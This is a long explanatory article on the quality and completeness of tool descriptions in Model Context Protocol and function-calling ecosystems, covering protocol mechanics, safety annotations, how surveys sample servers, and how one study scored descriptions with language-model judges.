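# Quality and completeness of tool descriptions in public agent tool ecosystems

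## What a tool description contains and what an agent can see

An AI agent is a language model that acts through other software, for example by querying a database, sending an email or deleting a file. Each function the model can call in this way is a tool. The model finds out what a tool does from its description, a short natural-language text that the tool's author supplies along with the tool's name and a list of its parameters. The most widely used channel for these descriptions is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic proposed. Under MCP, separate programs called servers offer the tools, and anyone can write and publish a server. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official registry, a public list of servers, has tens of thousands of entries.

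In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a tool description as both a specification of the tool's behaviour and a prompt that steers the model's reasoning. An agent in the middle of a task usually has only this text, whereas a programmer with a poor manual can read the source code or ask a colleague. Several research groups have therefore surveyed public tools to measure how often descriptions omit parameters, limits or side effects (changes a call makes in the world, such as altering files or spending money), repeat names, or misstate what the code does.

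### How an agent finds and calls a tool

The user works in a host, an application such as a coding assistant or chat program that runs the model and forwards its tool calls. MCP's own documents often write "client" instead, meaning the component inside the host that talks to a server. The specification's page on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), defines two requests, `tools/list` and `tools/call`. Hasan and colleagues trace the whole sequence through a question about Apple's third-quarter income for 2025:

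1. The host sends each connected server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the definitions of its tools.
2. The host places these definitions in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it responds, next to the user's question.
3. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments. Here it picks `get_financial_statement`, with the ticker symbol AAPL and the quarterly income statement as the type.
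4. The host sends the server a `tools/call` request with that name and those arguments, and the server runs its code.
5. The server returns a result. The host passes it to the model, which writes an answer or makes another call.

A person can intervene between the model's choice of a tool and the call. The specification says a human should always be able to deny a call, but the protocol cannot enforce this. Yao and colleagues point out that the server can also ask the user a question through the host, which MCP calls elicitation, but only if the host supports it.

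Some wrong guesses are easy to correct. If the model sends a date in the wrong format, the server can return an error that explains the problem, and the model can try again. A wrong guess about a side effect is more serious, because by the time the tool returns a result, it has already sent the email or deleted the file.

Tool definitions also take up space in the context, and long lists raise the cost of every request. Some hosts now let the model search for tools as needed instead of loading them all. Hasan and colleagues note that this approach still depends on tool descriptions.

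The versioning page on the Model Context Protocol site gives 2026-07-28 as the current revision. It replaced the November 2025 revision, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the differences. The new revision removes the opening handshake between host and server, along with protocol-level sessions. A server may no longer vary its tool list between connections, though it may still show different tools to users with different permissions. Every tool list must now include the length of time a host can reuse its copy before asking again (five minutes in the specification's example). Studies from early 2026 describe the older handshake, but the order of listing, choosing and calling tools is the same.

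### The parts of a tool definition

Two parts of a tool definition, the name and the input schema, have formal rules. The name should be 1 to 128 characters long and unique within its server, though another server may use the same one. The input schema lists the parameters and their types in JSON Schema, a standard format for describing structured data. It must be a valid schema object even when the tool takes no parameters. Each parameter can have its own explanatory note. In the specification's weather example, the note for the `location` parameter is "City name or zip code". Anyone who scores descriptions has to decide whether to count these notes, since they may explain what the description leaves out.

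The optional parts are a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations. An output schema lists the fields of the result, such as a temperature in degrees Celsius. Annotations are true-or-false safety labels.

The specification's page on tools does not mark the description as optional, but the protocol's machine-readable schema, at least up to the November 2025 revision, requires only the name and the input schema. The page also sets no minimum length or required content for descriptions. The closest thing to a content requirement is non-binding advice that, for tools that create something lasting, such as a shopping basket, the description should state how long the server keeps what the tool creates. A server can therefore comply fully with the protocol while describing a tool in one uninformative line.

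### The four annotations and their defaults

A post on the project's official blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes the four annotations, their default values and some ways a host might use them. The post dates from March 2026, before the current revision, but that revision's changelog lists no changes to the annotations.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | Possible use by a host |
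|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation prompt if true |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite, as opposed to only adding | true | Show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry safely after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

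The destructive and idempotent labels matter only for tools that are not read-only. The defaults are deliberately pessimistic. A host that follows them assumes an unlabelled tool changes things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside its own system. Many servers ship without annotations, so the defaults often apply.

The annotation contrasts "destructive" changes with additive ones. Yao and colleagues use a wider definition, which covers any tool that can permanently erase or overwrite data, send a message, transfer funds or execute whatever command it receives. The wider definition is more useful for judging harm. For example, an email tool only adds a message to someone's inbox, so its author could reasonably label it non-destructive in the annotation, but nobody can take the message back.

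All four labels are hints, and the specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. According to the Model Context Protocol post, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered during the original review how a client could use a flag it cannot trust, and Basil Hosmer, another reviewer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. As a compromise, the specification lets each client decide how much weight to give them. In practice, according to the same post, most clients trust any server the user has installed and draw no finer distinctions. The description deserves the same caution as the labels, since the same author writes it and the protocol does not guarantee that it is true.

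### Function calling outside MCP

Agents also use tools without MCP. Many model providers offer function calling, in which a developer writes the tool definitions into an application and sends them to the model with each request. The model replies with a function name and arguments, and the developer's code runs the function. The model still works from a name, a description and a parameter schema, so the same questions about these texts apply to a catalogue of function-calling tools as to an MCP registry. The same company's tools often exist in both forms. For example, PayPal's agent toolkit supports MCP alongside Amazon Bedrock, LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and several other frameworks. With function calling, however, a surveyor has no server to query and must collect the definitions from application code or published datasets.

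### Visible text and hidden code

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, give a compact notation for what the model can and cannot see. They write a tool as four parts:

t = ⟨name, desc, schema, impl⟩

Here *desc* is the description, *schema* the input schema and *impl* the implementation, meaning the code that runs when the model calls the tool. The model sees only the first three:

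M = ⟨name, desc, schema⟩

Given a user's query *q*, the model chooses the tool that looks most probable in the light of the query and the visible parts:

t* = argmax P(t | q, M)

That probability does not depend on the tool's implementation. If two tools have identical names, descriptions and schemas, but one archives a folder and the other deletes it, the model cannot tell them apart before the call.

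Wang and colleagues derive two kinds of failure from this. The model may call no tool even though a suitable one exists, because its description is too vague to match the query. It may also call the wrong tool, because a broad or ambiguous description matches the query better than the right one does. Their formula covers only tool selection, not the damage that a correctly chosen tool can do through a side effect visible only in its code.

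The notation leaves out output schemas and annotations, which a host may or may not pass on to the model. Most MCP servers are open source, according to Wang and colleagues, and surveys that compare text with code depend on this. But an agent making an ordinary call does not read the repository, and when a server runs remotely, even a researcher cannot be sure that it runs the published code.

### A worked example: PayPal's create_invoice

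Hasan and colleagues reproduce a number of poor descriptions, including one from PayPal's official server. The tool is named `create_invoice`, and its whole description is "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Smithery's directory listing, *PayPal (verified)*, has the same text. An agent asked to bill a customer for two hours of work could easily find this tool and call it, but the description omits several details it would need first.

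PayPal's documents do not establish whether the tool's code sends the invoice to the customer or only creates it, and the agent has not read them. PayPal's API reference treats these as separate steps. The first request creates a draft, and a second makes the invoice payable, after which PayPal emails the customer a link to it. If the tool only creates the draft, a mistaken call leaves an invoice that nobody outside the business has seen. But the word "link" suggests something the customer can open and pay, and in PayPal's own walkthrough, the user asks only for an invoice to be created, yet the MCP client also sends it.

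Whether the agent can cancel the invoice afterwards depends on which other tools it has. The Smithery listing shows four, none of which cancels anything. The toolkit documentation in Glama's *PayPal Agent Toolkit* includes a separate tool for cancelling a sent invoice. In both cases, the description of `create_invoice` doesn't mention any way to undo the call.

If the agent calls the tool twice, it will probably create two invoices unless the tool's code checks for duplicates, because PayPal assigns an ID to each invoice that a successful request creates. A repeat call can follow a broken response stream. Under the current revision of MCP, the break loses the request in progress, and the client has to issue it again as a new request, even though the server may already have created the first invoice.

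In Glama's *Prompts*, another copy of PayPal's toolkit documentation, the input schema lists the recipient's email address and, for each item, a name, a quantity and a unit price. The price is a number with no currency. The email address might mean that PayPal will email the customer, or only that the draft records whom to bill.

If the tool has no annotations, a cautious host will treat it as destructive and unsafe to repeat, and will ask the user before running it. This is sensible, but the user may know no more than the agent about whether the customer will get an email.

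### Missing, vague, false and outdated information

The gaps in a description fall into four kinds, and finding each kind takes different evidence.

A tool description may omit information, such as what a repeated `create_invoice` call does. A reader can spot some omissions from the definition alone, like a parameter with no explanation. An unmentioned side effect is harder to find because someone has to read the code or run a test to learn that it exists.

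Vague information is present but allows more than one reading, as "Invoice Link" does. Hasan and colleagues give another example, a stock-price tool whose description includes the suggestion to "use start and end" but doesn't define these as parameters or give a date format. In their illustrative scenario, the model falls back on a broad preset period and fetches years of data to answer a question about one month. Careful readers can disagree about whether a phrase is vague.

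False information contradicts the code. If the description of `create_invoice` promised a draft but the code emailed the customer, the description would be false, and a reader could not tell from the text alone. Some defects could count as either false or missing information. Wang and colleagues classify "undeclared behavior" as an accuracy problem and "missing side effects" as a completeness problem, but a tool whose description doesn't mention that it deletes files could fit either category. Two surveys can therefore classify the same defect differently, so their totals for each kind of gap are not directly comparable.

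A description that was once correct can become outdated when an author changes the code without updating the description, or when a host keeps using a stored copy after the server has corrected the original. The freshness time in the current revision addresses only the stored copy. A survey that compares descriptions with code on a single date will record outdated descriptions as false, because showing that they were once correct requires an earlier version of the tool.

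## Choosing which tools to survey

There is no complete list of public MCP tools. Researchers measuring their descriptions have to find a list of servers, get the tool definitions from the servers or their source code, and decide what to do about servers that are broken, locked or listed twice. These choices determine which descriptions enter the sample, and so affect how many appear to be poor.

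### What each source leaves out

The official registry is a natural starting point because anyone can download all of it. It grows quickly, so any count of its size needs a date. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, a gain of about 195 a day. The registry has more entries than servers because each published version of a server gets its own entry. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, found 59,625 entries but only 18,688 distinct servers in a snapshot from 27 July.

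The registry also lacks the tool definitions that a survey needs. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded all 72,606 version records in August and found no definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. A record describes the server as a whole and points to an installable package, a remote address or a code repository, where the surveyor has to look for the tools.

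Many servers never appear in the official registry. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) combined directories, package registries, public configuration files and the logs that record new website certificates. By November 2026 they had collected 332,130 remote addresses, whereas in August Afsar had counted about 13,000 servers with a remote address in the registry. The registry was growing fast, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 25-fold difference in under three months.

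Commercial directories list more servers than the registry, but with a lot of overlap. *MCPZoo* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 129,059 listings from eight directories, which left 56,053 distinct servers after forks, mirrors and copies were removed. Still, no single directory is a good substitute for the rest. Wang and colleagues compared MCP.so, PulseMCP and Glama and found just 862 servers in all three, with 3,494 listed only on MCP.so.

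Researchers also cannot survey every directory. Pouryousef and colleagues found 155 candidate directories but could use only 41. Thirteen of the others block automated collection, including the two largest, PulseMCP and mcpservers.org. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did include PulseMCP among the nine directories they used for *My Credentials, Please*, and it supplied 84% of the servers they managed to start.

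A keyword search of GitHub can find servers that nobody has submitted to a directory, but it also returns unrelated projects. For *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub*, Toeppe, Barrak and Ksontini (2026) began with 3,238 repositories and kept 2,297. Some of the false matches referred to the Minecraft Coder Pack, which is also abbreviated MCP. The final set also includes client programs, which may not offer any tools.

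In larger searches, the number of repositories kept depends heavily on the filters. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, found 148,919 unique repositories. After removing empty and inactive projects, they kept those with at least three stars (a sign of popularity), at least three contributors or at least 50 commits, which left 33,319. Requiring all three would have left 3,703.

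Some surveys study only popular servers. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) ranks GitHub projects by stars and covers 1,856 tools from 100 of them. Such a sample may reflect what many users encounter, but it leaves out most of the ecosystem. Chidambaram and colleagues cite an earlier study of MCP.so in which most projects had fewer than ten stars. *MCP-Eco* (2026) measures use more directly, with 9,200 declarations from configuration files that link projects to the servers they adopt. It covers only public repositories, so it misses private and corporate use.

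Benchmarks are more selective still, because their servers have to run reliably in repeated tests. To study how servers change, *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) started with 906 servers from GitHub, 1,040 from Smithery and 1,912 from ModelScope, another directory. Only 515 remained after it removed those that could not be deployed.

Live remote servers provide current tool descriptions, but many do not respond or require a login. Of the 332,130 addresses that Pouryousef and colleagues contacted, 30.5% completed the opening handshake and 159,724 required credentials. The set of available servers also changes quickly. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found that 41.6% of confirmed servers had disappeared within three days.

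Sampling less popular servers separately ensures that a survey includes them. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) samples 50 servers from the top of Smithery's usage ranking, 50 from rank 201 onwards, 50 from rank 1,001 onwards and 29 from the official registry. Of these 179 servers, 76 accepted a connection. A simple average over such a sample would give the top 50 far more weight than their share of the directory, so an estimate for the whole directory has to correct for this.

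### Reading source code or querying servers

Source code lets a surveyor study servers that need a password or no longer run, and surveys such as *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) need it to check descriptions against the code. Reading code also avoids the risk of running unknown programs. Under the coding guide that Yao and colleagues used for destructive tools, coders may not install or run anything. They read each tool at a fixed commit, a dated snapshot of the code.

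Tool definitions can be hard to find because programmers register tools in different ways. Wang and colleagues identified eleven registration methods across several programming languages and searched the code for each. They left out fewer than 1,678 other servers, whose developers had devised their own variants.

Kraishan's census shows how much a source-code survey can miss. About 79% of the registry's servers linked to a usable GitHub address, but 2,548 of those links led to repositories that no longer existed. Kraishan obtained code for 14,353 servers, about two-thirds of the registry, and read at most 40 files from each repository. The scanner found 69,027 tool declarations in only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Some of the others probably define their tools in files beyond the 40-file limit or in a form the scanner did not recognise.

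Querying a server avoids this search. The surveyor receives the definitions a host would, including any the server generates at startup, even if the published code differs. Listing the tools does not call any of them.

The main difficulty is getting servers to run. Local servers run on the user's computer, so querying one means installing and executing a stranger's code. For this reason, Trofimov and Novikov excluded 9,454 servers that had no remote address. They queried the other 9,234 and received tools from 4,838, but did not record why most of the rest failed to connect.

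The share of servers that start also varies by programming language. In Huang and colleagues' local sample, 86.3% of Python servers started, compared with 72.7% of those written for Node.js (a system for running JavaScript), 23.5% of Go servers and 11.9% of Rust servers. A survey of running servers can therefore leave out most servers in some languages, even if its original list included them.

### A random draw from the registry

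Afsar tested what a survey yields when the surveyor neither hand-picks nor repairs servers. The starting list had 7,258 active servers that users install from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. These servers run locally and communicate over stdio (standard input and output). Afsar drew 400 of them at random, using a published seed so that others can repeat the draw.

A test program launched each server once, without credentials or repairs. If the handshake succeeded, the program requested the server's list of tools and checked their input schemas against the specification.

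| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completed the handshake | 195 | 48.8% |
| Handshake failed | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package unavailable | 2 | 0.5% |

Failed handshakes were nearly three times as common as missing credentials, the usual explanation for a server that researchers cannot test. Some of the 150 servers that failed the handshake may still work. Wu and colleagues name missing configuration and hard-coded file paths as common reasons for failure, and a user who knows the right settings could fix some of these problems. Afsar tried each server only once, so 48.8% is a lower bound on the share that could start.

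The same test program started 16 of 24 servers, or 66.7%, in a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers. Tools in that set also appeared better labelled, as 41.5% lacked any safety annotation, compared with 58.8% in the random sample. Afsar attributes the 17.9-point gap in start rates between the two samples to selection. However, with only 24 servers, the 95% confidence interval for the hand-picked set runs from about 47% to 82%, which includes the random sample's result. A gap in this direction is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

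Filtering may also explain why Huang and colleagues started a much larger share of Node.js servers than Afsar did. They had already removed forks, archived projects and servers whose code was unavailable.

The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools, all but seven of which had a description. None of the input schemas had a fatal error, such as an invalid type or a malformed list of required parameters, so the share of all working servers with such an error is probably below about 1.5%. But a schema can pass this check even if none of its parameters have descriptions.

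The sample was drawn from local npm servers, whose share of the registry fell from 35.1% in July to 30.7% in August, while the share of servers available only remotely rose from 42.6% to 49.7%. The sample excluded Python packages and remote servers. The results on schemas and descriptions cover only the sampled servers that started without credentials.

### MCPZoo and repaired servers

MCPZoo takes the opposite approach and tries to repair servers so that they run. Wu and colleagues used an automated agent to read each server's code and write a configuration for Docker, which packages a program with the software it needs. If the build failed, the agent read the error log and revised the configuration until the build worked or the agent reached a limit on attempts. They counted a server as runnable only if it also responded to basic MCP requests, including a request for its tool list.

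In December 2025, 16,356 of the collection's 56,053 distinct servers (29%) could run. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) expanded it to 64,611 distinct servers, of which 37,288 (58%) could run. They used several agents that also repaired faults at run time.

Repairing servers that fail to start helps researchers study what authors have written, because it recovers tool lists that a single launch would miss. It is less suitable for estimating what users encounter, because most users will not rebuild a broken server. The two versions of MCPZoo also show that the share of runnable servers depends partly on how much repair work the researchers did.

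Chen and colleagues then used the collection to test existing security scanners. The scanners marked 96.89% of servers as risky, so their warnings are of little help to someone choosing between servers. Fewer than half of the alerts in a hand-checked sample were correct, and different scanners gave inconsistent results.

Kraishan found that accuracy also depends on what a scanner looks for. In a hand-checked sample, 93% of alerts about dependencies without a fixed version were correct, compared with 17% of alerts about command injection, where outside input can make a server run unintended commands. Kraishan corrected the totals by multiplying the number of servers flagged for each problem by the share of its alerts that were correct. This lowered the estimated share of servers with a serious problem from 11.14% to roughly 7.6%. One person did all the hand-checking, so the correction depends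 on that person's judgement.

Surveys of tool descriptions often use automated checks. If a program flags a thousand descriptions as vague, someone has to read a sample of them before relying on the total. They also have to read a sample of the unflagged descriptions to find out what the program missed.

### Repeated tools in function-calling catalogues

Before MCP, surveys of agent tools usually covered one platform at a time. Pouryousef and colleagues cite 2024 studies of ChatGPT plugins and custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure for particular tasks. For function calling more generally, tool definitions are easiest to collect from benchmarks, which pair tools with test questions for a model.

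Afsar compared two such benchmarks, version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and the English part of UltraTool, with the 2,766 tools from the random draw. Afsar first removed exact repeats, which have the same name and description as another tool. Afsar then looked for near-duplicates by comparing the words and word pairs in each name and description, giving more weight to distinctive ones. The resulting score, cosine similarity, is 0 for texts with no terms in common and 1 for texts with the same weighted mix of terms. The near-duplicates in this table scored at least 0.70.

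| Catalogue | Raw records | Exact repeats | Near-duplicates | Near-duplicates across servers or tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Real MCP tools | 2,766 | 0.4% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| BFCL v4 | 8,726 | 68.8% | 16.7% | 16.4% |
| UltraTool | 14,084 | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Exact repeats are normal in a benchmark, since several questions can use the same tool. UltraTool's 14,084 rows contain 2,032 distinct tools, so each appears about seven times on average. A survey of tools that keeps these repeats would count a poor description once for every task that uses the tool.

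Near-duplicates among real MCP tools always came from the same server as each other, where one author had written families of tools for listing, getting and creating the same kind of item. In BFCL, nearly all near-duplicates were spread across separate tasks. UltraTool had fewer near-duplicates than the real tools, so the problem is not common to all benchmarks.

Part of the contrast comes from how the catalogues group their tools. With exact repeats removed, BFCL averages 1.8 tools per task and the MCP sample averages 14.2 per server, so BFCL has far fewer chances for two similar tools to fall in the same group. The comparison also leaves out seven of BFCL's 20 files, including those for multi-turn tasks, because they contain no tool lists.

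The absence of near-duplicate descriptions across MCP servers does not show that developers work independently. Afsar cites a study by Kim and colleagues that found widespread code copying among 7,508 MCP repositories. People may copy a server's code and rewrite its descriptions, which a comparison of wording would miss. Such a comparison would also treat two tools with different descriptions as distinct, even if they shared a name or did the same job and an agent might confuse them.

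### Comparing the main surveys

The surveys in this table differ in what they count and where their servers came from. The dates are publication dates, and the data can be much older. For example, Wang and colleagues collected their servers in March 2025, almost a year before their paper appeared.

| Survey | Date | Population | Unit counted | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | February 2026 | 10,831 servers from five sources | Cases of each defect | Extract definitions from code; a language model identifies defects |
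| *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* | June 2026 | Public servers with source code | Description paired with its code | A language model compares the text with the code |
| Chen and colleagues | July 2026 | 64,611 distinct servers, 37,288 of them runnable | Servers and scanner alerts | Repair and run servers; check a sample of alerts by hand |
| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* | July 2026 | 100 popular GitHub servers | 1,856 tools | Query running servers |
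| Afsar | August 2026 | 400 random npm servers, 195 of which ran | Servers and 2,766 tools | Launch each server once and query it |
| Kraishan | September 2026 | 14,353 registry servers with available code | Servers | Search the code for known patterns |
| Trofimov and Novikov | September 2026 | 4,838 remote registry servers that returned tools | 98,291 tools | Query servers without calling tools |
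| Huang and colleagues | October 2026 | 4,806 local servers that started | Servers and code findings | Run servers, scan their code and test selected cases |
| Yao and colleagues | November 2026 | Destructive tools on public servers, and the hosts that call them | Tools and hosts | Read code at a fixed commit |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | November 2026 | 101,363 open remote addresses and 122,656 packages | Servers, packages and ads | Query servers, call read-only tools and read package code |

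The same data can give very different percentages per tool and per server. Suppose nine servers each offer one well-described tool, and a tenth offers 91 tools with vague descriptions. Then 10% of the servers have a problem, but 91% of the tools do. Real samples are also uneven. In Afsar's sample, the median server had eight tools, and the two largest had 422 between them, about 15% of the total. In the census by Trofimov and Novikov, one publisher supplied 26% of the servers and 45% of the tools.

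The gap can also go the other way if a survey counts every server with at least one poor description. If a share *p* of descriptions is poor and the defects occur independently, the chance that a server with *n* tools has at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of descriptions are poor, a server with one tool has a 10% chance of being counted as having at least one poor description. A server with 11 tools, the median in Trofimov and Novikov's census, has a 69% chance. The true figure would probably be lower, because one author usually writes all of a server's descriptions and defects therefore tend to cluster. But larger servers would still look worse, even if their authors wrote just as carefully.

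Counting defects is also complicated because one description can have several. If each of the 91 vague descriptions in the example had two defects, there would be 182 defects among 100 tools, and dividing 182 by 100 would not give the share of tools with a problem. One mistake can also affect several tools. Huang and colleagues count a flaw in shared code as one finding, even if many tools use that code.

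The unit of counting is sometimes unclear even within one survey. Wang and colleagues report a count of 3,449 for wrong parameter meanings, but describe it as servers in one place and instances in another. If it counts servers, they make up 32% of the 10,831 sampled, but if it counts individual tools or parameters, the number of servers is the wrong denominator. To compare this result with another survey's, a researcher would need the record for each tool, including its server and publisher, and would have to recount both datasets in the same way.

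## Scoring descriptions for missing information

Almost every tool in Afsar's random sample had some description, so researchers looking for missing information have to judge whether the text covers what an agent needs. They must decide what a description should contain and how much detail is enough, and their results depend heavily on these decisions. One survey found poorly explained parameters in 84.3% of tools, while another counted 1,285 cases of missing parameter descriptions among 10,831 servers.

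### Six components and a five-point scale

Hasan and colleagues started from Anthropic's documentation on writing tool descriptions. They then used OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and compiles reports, to find 15 sources of further advice, including tutorials, blog posts, research articles and Reddit discussions. Two of the researchers read these independently and listed the parts of a description that each source recommended, which gave six components.

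Of the 15 sources, nine mentioned purpose and eight mentioned parameter explanations, but only three mentioned examples and two mentioned limitations. The scoring rubric gives all six components the same weight.

A description gets a score from 1 to 5 on each component, and 3 is the lowest acceptable. Hasan and colleagues call a score below 3 a "description smell", after "code smell", a programmers' term for a sign of poor design in code that may still work. The table shows what a description needs to score 3, how many tools scored lower, and how closely the judges agreed, on a scale explained below.

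| Component | Requirement for a score of 3 | Smell | Share of tools | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Purpose | A basic explanation, even without details of behaviour or output | Unclear Purpose | 56.0% | 0.82 |
| Guidelines | An implied context for use, even without explicit boundaries | Missing Usage Guidelines | 89.3% | 0.85 |
| Limitations | A vague or incomplete statement of limits | Unstated Limitations | 89.8% | 0.84 |
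| Parameter explanation | Basic information, even without the effect on behaviour | Opaque Parameters | 84.3% | 0.90 |
| Length and completeness | Two to three sentences that are somewhat complete | Underspecified or Incomplete | 79.1% | 0.76 |
| Examples | An even mix of explanation and examples | Exemplar Issues | 77.9% | 0.62 |

The researchers' example of a good description comes from the Sequential Thinking server, which helps a model reason in steps. It opens with what the tool does, lists five situations in which to use it, explains nine parameters and ends with ten instructions. One of their examples of a poor description, for a tool called `read_mail`, is just "Retrieves the content of a specific email." An agent can tell from this roughly what the tool is for, but not how to identify the email, whether the tool returns attachments, or whether the call marks the message as read.

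No component directly covers side effects. A description of a file-deletion tool could explain the tool's purpose, parameters and limits well enough to pass without mentioning that deletion is permanent. A high score therefore does not mean an agent has the information it needs to judge risk.

### Turning three scores into a verdict

The sample consists of 856 tools on 103 servers, as they stood in August 2025. Hasan and colleagues took the servers from four earlier studies that had evaluated agents on real MCP servers and published their code. Official organisations maintain 23 of the servers, and the open-source community maintains the other 80. Like other benchmark samples, this one is selective, so its percentages may not hold for public servers in general.

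Three language models acted as judges: GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each comes from a different developer, which reduces the risk that one model family's preferences decide the result. All three used the same written rubric to score every tool on every component, for a total of 15,408 scores.

A tool has a smell if the mean of its three scores for a component is below 3:

(s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3 < 3

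The judges scored the description of `airbnb_search` 3, 2 and 3 for how clearly it states the tool's purpose. The mean is about 2.67, so the description has the Unclear Purpose smell. The description of `find_nearby_places` received three 5s and passed.

Two of the three judges thought the purpose of `airbnb_search` was acceptable, so it would have passed on a majority vote. Because scores are whole numbers, a tool needs a total of at least 9 to pass, and a single 2 fails it if the other two judges each give a 3, the lowest acceptable score. Using the mean can also pass a tool that two judges found inadequate, as with scores of 5, 2 and 2.

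To measure agreement, Hasan and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. In the version they chose, it is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from real differences between tools:

ICC = tool variance / (tool variance + judge variance + residual variance)

Judge variance is high if one model is consistently stricter than the others, and residual variance covers the remaining disagreements. By the convention the researchers follow, values from 0.5 to 0.75 are moderate and values from 0.75 to 0.9 are good. Only the examples component, at 0.62, is moderate.

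These values are for a single judge, and the average of three judges is more reliable. For examples, dividing the judge and residual variances by three in the same formula gives about 0.83. But the three models could still agree closely on a wrong score if they all misread an instruction in the same way.

### What the judges found

The study's headline result is that 97.1% of the 856 tools had at least one smell. Only 25 had none. Hasan and colleagues posted the paper in February 2026 and revised it on 31 May. The revision appears to have kept the headline figures, since *97% of MCP Tool Descriptions Are Broken* (Tiwari, 2026), a post on an MCP testing service's site, still gave 97.1% and 56% in August.

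Descriptions that are good in one way tend to be good in others. In the sample, 25 tools passed on all five of purpose, guidelines, limitations, parameters and examples, but fewer than one would have if the smells occurred independently at the rates in the table. About 10% of all tools passed on limitations, compared with 64 (72%) of the 89 that passed on both purpose and guidelines. It seems some authors document their tools carefully and most write only a line or two.

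Official servers did not have clearly better descriptions than community ones. Hasan and colleagues compared the two groups' median scores with a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether one group tends to rank above the other. The smallest p-value among the six components was 0.17, and all six rose to 1.0 after correcting for multiple tests.

The test statistics also roughly indicate the size of any difference. If every official server is paired with every community server, one group (the same one throughout) scores higher in 41% to 53% of pairs, depending on the component, with ties counted as half. No difference would give 50%. With only 23 official servers, the test could easily miss a real gap of ten percentage points. A well-known company's name is therefore weak evidence of a good description, but the study does not show that the two groups are equal.

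### How much the 97.1% depends on the rubric

A rubric with many requirements will fail most texts, so it helps to know which requirements account for the overall failure rate. Hasan and colleagues report how many tools remain free of smells as they add components to the rubric one at a time.

| Components a tool must pass | Tools that pass | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Purpose | 376 | 44.0% |
| Purpose and guidelines | 89 | 10.4% |
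| Purpose, guidelines and limitations | 64 | 7.5% |
| All of these and parameter explanation | 26 | 3.0% |
| All of these and examples | 25 | 2.9% |

Without the requirement for examples, one more tool counts as smell-free, which raises the smell-free share from 2.9% to 3.0%. The share is therefore low whether or not examples are required. Description length doesn't affect the 2.9% figure, which covers only the other five components.

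The scores for examples are hard to interpret. The judges were told to give a 5 to a description that explains the tool fully, even if it has no examples, and a 1 to a description that has only examples. A short description without examples fits neither score. Yet the median score for examples was 1.0 among the 202 tools that the researchers later used to test agents. The judges were probably marking tools down for having no examples or too little text of any kind, so the 77.9% figure is not a reliable count of tools with badly chosen examples.

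The researchers' definition and the judges' instructions also differ on length. The definition requires at least three to four sentences, while the instructions allow a score of 3 for two to three sentences, so a one-sentence description is too short under both.

Requiring guidelines causes the largest drop in the table, from 376 passing tools to 89. Most tool authors do not explain when an agent should use their tool or choose another. This omission matters on a host with several similar tools, but much less if only one tool could do the job. A rubric that scores each description alone cannot account for that difference.

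A short, exact description can therefore fail for reasons other than its length. Suppose a tool has no parameters and its description is "Returns the current time in UTC, in ISO 8601 format." An agent would probably need nothing else. But the description states no limitations, which earns a 1 under the rubric, and gives little or no guidance on when to use the tool. The judges must also score its parameter explanation, because the scale has no "not applicable" option.

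Another weakness of the limitations score is that the judges saw the text that the server sends to a host, but not the code. They could tell that a description mentioned no limits, but not whether the tool had any worth mentioning. "Unstated Limitations" therefore covers both descriptions that omit an important restriction and descriptions of tools that have none.

The rubric is also strict about parameters. A tool scores 1 if its parameter explanations are "only provided in schema form", even though an agent normally receives the schema together with the description. Read literally, the rubric would give no credit for the note "City name or zip code" in the MCP specification's weather example.

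The table shows the most this rule could have changed the headline figure. Of the 64 tools that passed on purpose, guidelines and limitations, 38 failed on parameters. Even if all 38 had excellent notes in their schemas, at most 64 tools would be smell-free, so at least 92.5% would still have at least one smell.

Lowering the pass mark of 3, which Hasan and colleagues acknowledge is subjective, would not change most of the results much either. Among the 202 tools in the agent tests, the median score was 1.0 for guidelines, limitations, parameters and examples, and 1.3 for length. At least half of the tools would therefore fail on each of these components even with a pass mark of 2. The results for purpose are more sensitive to the pass mark, because the median was 2.0 and many tools scored close to the mark, as `airbnb_search` did.

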